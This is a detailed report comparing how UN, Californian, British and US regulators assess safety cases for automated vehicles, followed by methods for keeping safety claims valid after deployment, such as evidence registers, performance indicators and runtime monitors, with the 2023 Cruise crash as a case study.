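On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree technical rules for vehicles, approved two sets of rules on automated driving systems. According to UN News (2026), the rules give countries common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. Both sets have the same technical requirements, but they fall under different treaties because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members mostly use type approval, in which a public authority examines a type of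 vehicle before anyone may sell it and the other members recognise the result. The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The global technical regulation entered the UN's registry on the day of the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists eleven countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union as voting in favour, with three abstentions. But the regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law.

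Regulation 185 is still a draft, according to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, although news reports usually describe it as adopted. It will count as adopted and take effect six months after the notice, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so it would apply to the shuttle.

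### What the UN safety case must contain

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft by the American law firm Sidley, describes a safety case of the usual form, whose top claim is that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer uses the safety case to show that it has defined its safety objectives, identified and controlled the hazards, and tested the system enough for its intended scope.

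"Free from unreasonable risk" is an unqualified claim, but the manufacturer must describe the operational design domain in some detail, covering geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, light, traffic and other road users. The manufacturer must also explain how the system responds to failures, for example with backup equipment, a fallback manoeuvre or the removal of some functions. A June 2026 amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, adds a duty to document the scope and identify the limitations of each set of simulation tools.

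The UN rules are more specific about operating conditions than about the other five parts of a qualified claim. They set no numerical threshold for safety and, as Sidley points out, no quantitative performance requirements. The shuttle's developer could submit its claim of at most 1 failure to yield in 1,000 encounters, but it would have to justify that figure itself. The authority would have to decide whether a shuttle that fails to yield once every five days poses an unreasonable risk.

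### Audits, tests and guidance

The authority also examines the manufacturer. The UN rules require manufacturers to run a safety management system, made up of the people, responsibilities and procedures for handling safety from development until after the vehicle is on the road. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company check this system periodically. According to a summary of the draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the authority's checks include verifying that the company's safety policy recognises the risks of automated driving and explains who is responsible for what.

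An audit like this covers only the manufacturer's methods, so the authority also looks at the evidence about the vehicle. It judges whether the manufacturer's simulations, track tests and road tests suit the claims, and it may ask for demonstrations or further tests.

These confirmatory tests check the manufacturer's results and do not replace them. A few dozen clean runs on a track would add little support for a claimed low failure rate, but one failure in a scenario the manufacturer claimed the system could handle would be a good reason to distrust the rest of the file.

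The regulation itself has traceability problems. In September 2026 British officials compared its requirements with its assessment section and found that some requirements had no matching assessment provision and some assessment provisions had no matching requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of their paper, they asked whether to align the assessment section, simplify it or remove it. Until the drafters close these gaps, two authorities could examine different things and both believe they had followed the text.

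A guidance document is meant to reduce such differences. It covers the structure of a safety case, the description of the ODD, confirmatory testing and templates for in-service reports, but introduces no new obligations. Experts worked through nearly 60 change requests at a meeting in Brussels in July 2026. In September they asked to send the document to the World Forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If that timetable holds, manufacturers could apply for approval under Regulation 185 about two months before the guidance is final.

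Some harder problems will take longer to resolve. At a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, Japan proposed a plan for dealing with end-to-end systems, which rely on a single AI model. Its paper lists three difficulties: seeing how such a model reaches decisions, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. British officials asked whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle it goes into. That would avoid repeated assessments, but the supplier might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear. The vehicle maker would also depend on the supplier's exported conditions and might not know them all. A working group has until January 2029 to deliver amendments.

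### Why there are so few pass marks

In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs reproduces the session report. This choice needs explaining because pass/fail criteria are easier to check and harder to dispute.

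*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes specific requirements from general ones, with examples from Regulation 157, an earlier UN rule for systems that keep a car in its lane. A specific requirement often comes with a measurement and a reference value. At 60 km/h, for instance, Regulation 157 requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds to the vehicle in front. Testers can measure the gap, and the manufacturer can include all the results in its safety case.

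Regulation 157 also requires that the system not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. No single test can show this. The manufacturer must first identify which collisions are foreseeable, then use quantified evidence to argue that its system prevents the ones a competent driver would prevent. On a city street, most of what matters for safety falls under this kind of general requirement. A fixed list of tests would also encourage developers to prepare for those tests, and a shuttle that had learned to handle forty staged crossings might still fail at a different one.

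The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' trade association, supported ratification of the global technical regulation and welcomed its combination of simulation, track and road tests. But it complained that the text doesn't define how much validation is "sufficient", so a manufacturer could face open-ended demands for more testing. It also argued that rules about a company's internal processes set no minimum level of safety, and that third-party review doesn't make the judgement less subjective.

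The carmakers, who have an interest in lighter rules, object that the regulation is too vague about how much validation is sufficient and too detailed about simulation, where it covers even the qualifications of individual staff. The first complaint is still sound, because the regulation gives assessors no numerical threshold for sufficient evidence.

Their objection to the rule on collisions is stronger. The draft states that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions", which no amount of testing could show. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation adds that sensors can be blocked, other people behave unpredictably and vehicles need distance to stop. It would prefer a requirement based on unreasonable risk, which the draft already uses as its general standard. That would be easier to defend, but somebody would still have to decide which risks are unreasonable.

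### The competent and careful driver

The UN text requires the driving system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says this standard can't currently be measured, because the text doesn't define the driver or explain how a manufacturer would demonstrate equivalence. It asked instead for objective measures based on particular scenarios.

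The comparison with a human driver depends heavily on which driver the manufacturer picks. At 25 km/h the shuttle stops within 11.5 metres. A human driver at the same speed who brakes twice as hard, at 6 m/s², would stop within 11.0 metres with a reaction time of 1 second, or 14.4 metres with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Both reaction times are plausible for an attentive driver. If a pedestrian steps out 11.2 metres ahead, the faster-reacting driver stops in time and the shuttle doesn't, but the shuttle still stops almost three metres shorter than the slower-reacting driver.

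In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which the manufacturer would explain how it had applied the standard, and the drafting group developed the wording in July. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises the result, in which the "competent and careful" driver is a general concept for comparison, independent of any particular technology. Manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and take account of national differences. They may compare the system with a reference driver, as in the calculation above, or with the behaviour expected of a good driver, or they may combine approaches. The guidance does not treat any single approach as better.

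A manufacturer that uses data on real drivers should select and interpret the data appropriately. Beating an average for all drivers, such as Waymo's benchmark, doesn't show that a vehicle matches a careful driver.

This is a reasonable compromise while researchers are still working out which collisions a competent driver would prevent. But it doesn't end the dispute, because the manufacturer now chooses the comparison and each authority has to decide whether the choice was fair. An authority that accepts the slower driver for one company will find it awkward to insist on the faster one for the next.

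### Permits in California

California's April 2026 rules require manufacturers to have a safety case to get a permit. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has traditionally issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and service to the public. Each stage calls for a broader claim than the last.

The 2018 deployment rules already required a manufacturer to identify the operational design domain (ODD) in its application and certify that its vehicles could not drive autonomously outside it. A safety case should add an argument that the vehicle is safe within the ODD.

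A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 showed the gap between the two. A human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the vehicles unsafe for the public and found that the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

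The crash happened within the permits' geographic limits. The flaw was in the strategy for reaching safety. Pulling over is usually sensible, but a safety case that relied on it would need evidence that the car can tell whether someone is underneath before it moves. An assessor could have asked for that evidence in advance, but might not have thought to.

### Great Britain's self-driving test

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes limits in the legal test for self-driving. To pass the "self-driving test", a vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, with nobody watching the vehicle or the road in order to intervene immediately, and it must be capable of doing so "safely and legally". Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and legally if the risk that it commits a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

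The second definition is more realistic than its UN counterpart, which requires the system to comply with traffic rules. A developer can gather evidence about the risk of infractions, but a single ambiguous road marking could lead to an infraction that disproves a claim of perfect compliance. However, the Act doesn't specify a numerical threshold for "acceptably low".

A vehicle can pass the test for only some locations and circumstances, in which case the authorisation must specify them for each self-driving feature. The shuttle's authorisation might cover Route A in daylight and dry weather, at up to 25 km/h. To run the service after dark, the developer would need a wider authorisation and new evidence to support it.

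The Secretary of State for Transport grants authorisations and must judge safety with the help of a published statement of principles. Under the Act, the statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain is better with them than without them. The government put ten draft principles out for consultation in June 2026.

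A fleet of autonomous vehicles could make the roads safer without being as safe as careful drivers. Suppose average drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and careful drivers have 2. A fleet with 3 would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but more dangerous if it mainly replaced the most careful ones.

The Act doesn't require a safety case and leaves much of the detail to regulations. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that developers submit a safety case with their application. This would be the natural way to show that a vehicle passes the test in the places named. After authorisation, a designated company is responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to pass. If it doesn't, the Secretary of State can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and the company may have to pay a penalty. Withholding safety information or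 giving false safety information can be a crime.

### China and the United States

China helped draft the UN rules and voted for the global technical regulation. In January 2026 its representative told the UN's working party on automated vehicles that China's national regulation was based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions to fit its own system. The draft requires a safety case, so a national rule based on it would presumably require one too, but her statement didn't mention safety cases. In June China confirmed that it was willing to implement the global regulation.

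The United States also voted in favour, but Sidley expects that it "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into national law. Its federal vehicle standards have to be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can certify their own vehicles. A braking distance fits this system well. A requirement to submit "a valid Safety Case", which NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists among the contents of the draft UN rules, doesn't fit it easily, because someone has to judge whether the case is valid. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the federal regulator.)

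No federal rule requires a safety case for automated vehicles. NHTSA is adapting its existing standards to vehicles without human drivers and has begun work on performance requirements for driving systems. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, and in July 2026 it opened a consultation on about fifteen possible chapters, including one on safety cases. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, so final guidance is unlikely before then.

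Federal law limits some vehicles in a way that resembles a qualified claim. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption to sell a vehicle that doesn't meet every federal standard, perhaps because it has no steering wheel. For automated vehicles, manufacturers usually argue that the vehicle or its new safety feature is at least as safe as one that meets the standard. NHTSA used to attach few terms to these exemptions, and those terms stayed fixed for the vehicle's lifetime.

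NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a more flexible approach to exemptions that the agency announced in June 2025. Each exemption now comes with an operational authorisation that fits what the driving system can do at the time. A company might start with a small, slow service in one district and ask for wider permission later. The agency's first review can then focus on present capabilities, without setting conditions for every future version.

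This is close to how Aurora extended its truck routes, except that the regulator would set the boundary. It could give the public many of the benefits of a limited claim. But an authorisation only sets where a company may drive, and without a safety case there may be no connected argument for why driving there is safe. These limits also never apply to vehicles that meet all existing standards, because those vehicles don't need an exemption. For them, NHTSA relies largely on crash reports, investigations and its power to require a recall when a defect poses an unreasonable risk.

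In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act to replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. If it became law, California might lose some of its power to demand a safety case, depending on how the final text treated state permits.

### Limited permission, general standard

The table compares the decision that each authority makes. It leaves out China, whose approach follows the UN text.

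| Regime | What the applicant must show | Where the limits appear | Main evidence | Who decides | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | No unreasonable risk; at least the level of a competent and careful driver | ODD described by the manufacturer | Safety case, audit of the management system, tests | National approval authority | It refuses or withdraws approval |
| California | The vehicle is safe for public roads | ODD in the permit application | Safety case and test record | Department of Motor Vehicles | It refuses, suspends or revokes the permit |
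| Great Britain | The vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Locations and circumstances in the authorisation | Left largely to regulations | Secretary of State | The minister refuses, changes, suspends or withdraws authorisation |
| US federal exemption | Usually, safety at least equal to the standard | Operational authorisation | Application to the regulator; no required safety case | NHTSA | It refuses the exemption or narrows the terms |

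All four regimes can limit where and when a vehicle drives itself, but none sets an overall failure rate or a level of confidence. Their standards use the words "unreasonable", "acceptably safe" and "careful", so the people who apply the rules have to decide both.

Regulators have good reasons not to write one number into law. A rate that suits the shuttle at 25 km/h would be far too lenient for a truck at motorway speed, and an early figure might soon look too strict or too lenient. But an authority could require each applicant to state its own threshold and confidence level, fix them before testing and defend them in the safety case. The UN rules allow this but don't require it.

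The omission matters most under the 1958 agreement, because members recognise each other's approvals. Suppose one authority accepts a failure to yield in 1 of 1,000 encounters and another would accept only 1 in 10,000. A manufacturer can get approval from the first and then sell the vehicle in the second country. If the approval documents give no figure, officials in the second country may not know that they would have disagreed.

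## How claims are kept true after deployment

An authority approves the shuttle as it is on one day, but the shuttle may run for years. A claim that had enough support at approval can lose it in three ways. The developer may change the system, for example by retraining the pedestrian detector. The surroundings may change, as when a school opens beside Route A. Or the operator may run the shuttle outside its stated limits, as happened after dark in December. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a claim can lapse without any obvious failure, from causes as small as recalibrating a sensor.

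When the system changes, the developer traces which evidence the change affects. The operator measures whether the claim still holds in service, to detect changes in the surroundings. The software checks the shuttle's limits while it drives, to keep it inside them.

### Release 4.3

Suppose the developer retrains the detector on new images and issues release 4.3, with no other changes. The shuttle claim names release 4.2 and expires at the next release, so it doesn't cover 4.3. The developer needs a new claim and wants to know how much of the old evidence can support it.

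As a first step, the developer can follow the trace links from the detector to every result that depends on it, because each test record lists the item tested.

| Evidence for release 4.2 | Effect of the new detector | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of Route A; tests of the speed limiter and brakes | None | Keeps it |
| Delay of 0.5 seconds between detection and braking | The new detector may be slower | Measures the delay again |
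| Track test TR-118, with 800 mannequin encounters | The test used the old detector | Reruns it |
| Tests of the planning software | The planner is the same but receives different detections | Reruns them with the new detector |
| 299 tests of the emergency brake | The brake is the same, but the new detector may miss different people | Keeps the result for the brake, and checks it against the new detector's misses |
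| 3,000 encounters without a failure | They tested the old combination of parts | Collects new encounters |

The delay is easy to overlook because the brakes have not changed. If the new detector takes 0.2 seconds longer to process an image, the shuttle's stopping distance from 25 km/h rises from 11.5 to 12.9 metres. The shuttle can still stop in time for a pedestrian detected at 15 metres, but the margin falls from 3.5 to 2.1 metres.

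The work in the last row costs the most, and the developer may be tempted to skip it if the new detector does better on the track. But a better detector can still make the shuttle less safe. Suppose the new one finds pedestrians two metres earlier, but the positions it reports jump around more from one image to the next. The planner might treat a jump towards the kerb as a person stepping back and maintain the shuttle's speed, so the shuttle would yield less often.

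The emergency brake has a similar problem. Its tests measured how often it fails when the main software doesn't respond to a mannequin. If release 4.2 mostly missed people in dark coats and 4.3 mostly misses people in wheelchairs, the brake has to stop for different people, and the old tests may be weak evidence that it will.

The old encounters might partly count as evidence, but collecting a new set with an attendant aboard takes only 15 dry days. That is probably easier than defending a belief that version 4.3 is no worse than version 4.2.

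### Evidence with an expiry date

R-BED, the evaluation method from Srivastava, turns this kind of tracing into a register. For each item of evidence, the register holds the exact configuration tested, the conditions, an owner, a date for review and, optionally, a date after which the evidence expires. It also lists the components that the evidence depends on and grades each dependency. The grade and the size of a change together determine what happens:

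| Dependency on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can't support new decisions until someone reruns the test, but it can support an existing permission until a set deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported returns to "unresolved".

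If the shuttle's developer treats the retrained detector as a major change, TR-118 becomes invalid because it depends critically on the detector. The planning tests have a "relevant" dependency on it, so they need to be rerun. The route survey is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the detector.

Permission to operate can't outlast the evidence behind it. By default, permission for a system that could cause severe harm must be renewed within 180 days, or within 90 if the system's controls or evidence are weak. The shuttle's claim may run until 31 December 2027, but under these defaults its permission would need renewing at least twice a year. Srivastava presents these periods as illustrations and did not derive them from data.

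The register relies on people to declare every dependency. If a record lists none, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest as a precaution. But a record that lists nine of its ten dependencies looks complete, and a change to the tenth doesn't trigger a retest.

Learned components also make it hard to grade the size of a change. A developer who adds 200 images to a training set of a million might call that a patch, but retraining can alter every weight in the network. Small changes can also add up, so twenty patches that each have "no effect" on a result could together produce a noticeably different shuttle. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules don't cover accumulated changes and suggests that organisations set a limit on them.

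### Rebuilding the argument automatically

When a test produces a new result, someone has to add it to the safety case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that would automate part of this work throughout a system's life.

The framework has three phases. Before deployment, engineers verify mathematical models of the system and link the results to goals in a GSN diagram. During operation, monitors check the assumptions behind those goals. If an assumption fails, or the calculated confidence in a goal drops below a threshold such as 0.95, the goal reopens. After an update, engineers sort the affected goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, then renew the evidence in an order based on its cost and its importance for safety.

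The case study is an imaginary robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear storage facility. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes a first threshold and halts it at a second. In both states it ignores commands from the operator. Using FDR, the researchers showed that their model of the controller never deadlocks and always responds to the same inputs in the same way. They used PRISM to analyse probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone, which the model sets at 1 per cent for each move.

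They also wrote a program that rebuilds part of the safety case. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties to check, the program reruns PRISM and rewrites the matching goals and evidence, which avoids copying errors. The program runs only when that list is saved, though, and a software update changes the model of the robot. An engineer who edits only the model would have to remember to save the list as well.

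Automation can also repeat a mistake. One property is meant to guarantee that the robot always halts when it meets critical radiation, but the printed formula requires every mission to meet critical radiation at some point and halt. The model gives critical radiation about a 2 per cent chance on each of at most four moves, so more than nine missions in ten never meet it. PRISM should therefore return "false" even for a perfect controller, and the program would copy that result into the safety case after every run.

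Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the first phase of their framework so far. Engineers still link the FDR results by hand and add the labels that monitors would need. The monitors and the tools for handling updates are future work, so the framework has not yet kept a real robot's safety case valid in service.

### When the surroundings change

The developer controls when release 4.3 comes out, but the operator has to measure something in service to find out whether pedestrians have started to behave differently. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write UL 4600, promotes a type of measurement called a safety performance indicator (SPI), which the standard also uses. Each SPI tests a particular claim in the safety case and has a threshold that, when crossed, indicates the claim may be false. An ordinary performance figure, such as passengers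 per day, may change without affecting any safety claim.

An SPI for the shuttle could look like this:

```
SPI-1      Failures to yield in each block of 3,000 encounters
Claim      G1: at most 1 failure in 1,000 encounters, within the stated limits
Source     Raw video from the shuttle, scored by people
Warning    3 failures in a block
Breach     7 failures in a block
```

People have to score the raw video because the shuttle's log can't include a pedestrian the detector never found. An indicator based on the log would look better as the detector got worse.

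After a warning, the operator puts an attendant back aboard and looks for a common cause in the three videos. A breach, which is seven failures in a block, is enough to refute G1, so the operator must stop the driverless service and tell the developer. Service resumes only after the developer has found the cause, checked which other claims it affects and supported G1 with new evidence. A single failure that injures someone should also stop the service, because the limit on severe failures is much stricter.

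The two thresholds make different errors. This table shows how likely a block is to reach each of them:

| True failure rate | Expected failures per block | Chance of a warning | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the limit) | 3 | 58% | 3% |
| 1 in 500 | 6 | 94% | 39% |
| 1 in 200 | 15 | Over 99% | 99% |

If the failure rate rises to twice the limit, each block has only a 39 per cent chance of recording a breach. A block takes 15 dry days, so the operator would wait more than five weeks on average to detect the change. The warning comes much sooner, but a shuttle that only just meets its claim would trigger it in more than half of all blocks. False alarms that frequent are tolerable for a warning, which costs an attendant's wages, but not for a rule that closes the service.

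SPI-1 also reveals a problem only after failures have happened. A second indicator could test assumption A1, that encounters in the tests resemble those in service. Suppose that in testing, 4 pedestrians in 1,000 stepped out less than 11.5 metres ahead, too close for the shuttle to stop from full speed. If people learn that the shuttle always yields, this rate may rise in service before the shuttle hits anyone. The operator could set a threshold of 8 in 1,000 and limit the shuttle to 15 km/h after a breach.

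*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a lack of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance rather than safety. It recommends recording near misses, unexpected stops and human corrections as well as accidents.

### Checking the limits while driving

The December failure needed a faster remedy than a monthly count. The shuttle should have detected the loss of daylight by itself. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, developers should specify five things for every condition they monitor. For daylight on Route A, they might be:

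- **Assumption:** the shuttle is driving in daylight.
- **Signal:** a light meter, read once a second.
- **Threshold:** the lowest reading in the developer's definition of daylight, plus a margin.
- **Response and deadline:** the shuttle stops in a marked bay within two minutes.
- **Authority:** the operator's duty manager decides when it may leave.

Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, extend this idea to several conditions at once. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed them at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, partly for machines that must work together without having been tested as a pair, such as a tractor and a baler from different makers. Before release, engineers write a certificate containing several guarantees, each with conditions that software can check during operation. Some conditions require another machine or component to offer a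 matching guarantee, while others concern things the machine can measure. The software then selects the strongest guarantee whose conditions all hold.

A simplified certificate for the shuttle might read:

```
Guarantee 1   Yields to pedestrians at up to 25 km/h
              if daylight, and dry for 30 minutes,
              and long-range sensors working,
              and images reach the detector within 50 ms

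Guarantee 2   Yields to pedestrians at up to 15 km/h
              if daylight, and dry for 30 minutes,
              and short-range sensors working

Otherwise     No guarantee: carry out the tested stopping procedure
```

If the long-range sensors fail, the shuttle slows down and continues under the second guarantee. The shuttle also checks the camera supplier's exported condition about image delay throughout the day, whereas previously the delay was measured only once, on release 4.2. But ConSerts don't reduce the evidence needed before release, since the developer has to support both guarantees. They also can't respond to a condition that nobody wrote into the certificate.

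The conditions in this example are either true or false, but a road that has been dry for 29 minutes is much like one that has been dry for 31. Some researchers therefore calculate a degree of confidence instead. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself after the driver leaves it at a drop-off point.

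One method starts with the hazard that the car fails to detect an object, and uses a fault tree to find the conditions that could contribute. Each condition has measurable bands. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the worst fog band covers visibility below 60 metres. These conditions feed a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities at each point. The network also takes in how well the training data covers the relevant scenarios, how thoroughly engineers have tested the detector, and how uncertain the detector's output is. To measure this uncertainty, the software analyses the same image several times with random parts of the detector's neural network switched off. Uncertainty is high if the results differ widely.

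While the car drives, the software feeds the current weather, road type and speed into the network, which returns an updated confidence score. The researchers demonstrated this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with weather that changed during the run. They didn't report how often a low score came before a detection failure, or how often the score fell without good reason, so the demonstration shows that software can calculate the score during a drive, but not that a car should act on it.

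An algorithm used simulations to learn rules for when a car is inside its operational design domain (ODD), but two of the published rules conflict. Under one, certain light and fog conditions put the car outside the ODD at any speed above about 44 km/h. Under the other, the same conditions put it inside at speeds above about 57 km/h if rain is below a certain level. In those conditions, a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain would be both inside and outside the ODD. A developer would have to find and resolve such conflicts before letting a vehicle use the rules.

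### When the monitor is wrong

A monitor can miss a real departure from the ODD or raise a false alarm, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose the shuttle is outside its limits for 1 minute in every 200. Its monitor detects 99 per cent of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. Over 20,000 minutes, or about six weeks of eight-hour days, the results would be:

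| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the limits (100 minutes) | 99 | 1 |
| Inside the limits (19,900 minutes) | 199 | 19,701 |

Two-thirds of the alarms are false, although the monitor is right 99 per cent of the time. Staff who see this every day may stop taking alarms seriously. False alarms can also cause harm directly, because each one makes the shuttle attempt a stop. If 1 in 100 of these attempts fails, the 199 false alarms would cause about two failed stops.

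The developer could make the monitor less sensitive. If false alarms fell to 0.1 per cent and detection to 90 per cent, there would be about 20 false alarms but 10 missed minutes. The better setting depends on how dangerous a missed minute is compared with an unnecessary stop. The developer should justify the choice in the safety case and test the monitor like any other part. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that monitors can fail through outdated information, wrong thresholds or a lost connection. A shuttle whose light meter is stuck at its noon reading would keep driving after dark without an alarm, so the developer must also decide what happens when the monitor fails.

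### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman and dragged her about 20 feet. The collision shows how much these methods could have done in a real case. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. The times below are in seconds from when the Cruise car hit her.

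| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the woman |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect to the car |
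| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a restricted mode |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The design relied on the car correctly classifying a collision to determine whether it was safe to move. Cruise explained that the car pulled over because it had classified the impact as coming from the side. Otherwise it would have made an emergency stop. Carrier Management (2024), a trade publication, lists three errors from Exponent's analysis: the software misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her and the car's own location. Because of a mapping error, the software did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane.

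In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA that after some collisions the cars might try to pull over when they should stay where they were, for instance if a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of them. According to a company statement in Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise had already installed a corrected version in its supervised test fleet. Cruise said the update addressed the underlying issues, but that leaves open whether the cars would now wait after any contact with a person or had only become better at recognising this type of collision.

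Checking the ODD would not have helped, because the car was below the speed limit on a street where it was allowed to drive. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and the published account contains no indication that an update or a change in the city made a sound claim false. The assumption about collisions was probably wrong from the start, in which case monitoring could not have kept the claim true.

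A count of serious collisions would also have come too late, because this collision would have been the first one counted. It would have been more useful to compare the software's classification of every contact, however slight, with what people saw on the video. Repeated disagreements would have shown that the classification was unreliable. It is unknown whether Cruise's cars had been in enough minor collisions to reveal this.

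Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be underneath. This condition would probably have prevented the dragging. In a ConSert, the guarantee that pulling over is safe would hold only if this condition were met. The car had tracked a woman for more than half a minute and then lost her when she was a few feet away, so the condition would have failed and the car would have stayed still. The shuttle's rule about driving to a marked bay when rain begins needs the same exception.

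One monitor did help, because the car slowed to a stop when the trapped woman's body made a wheel slip. Koopman reports that it might otherwise have dragged her as far as 100 feet. But the restricted mode began four seconds after the car started to move, and the software never recognised that a person was there. The remote staff were also too late, because the car waited only a twentieth of a second before pulling over and was already moving when they connected.

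Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. According to Koopman's account of Exponent's analysis, the car could have avoided hitting her by braking when she entered its lane. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, because the company commissioned them while trying to regain regulators' trust.

Information also moved slowly within Cruise after the crash. Remote staff saw and heard the collision within seconds, yet the response team first classed it as minor, and the crisis team didn't clearly establish the dragging until 3:45 the next morning. The chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event, and the company kept its fleet running. It stopped driverless service in California only on 24 October, when the state suspended its permits. In the three weeks between the crash and the suspension, its other cars could have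 made the same mistake after a collision.
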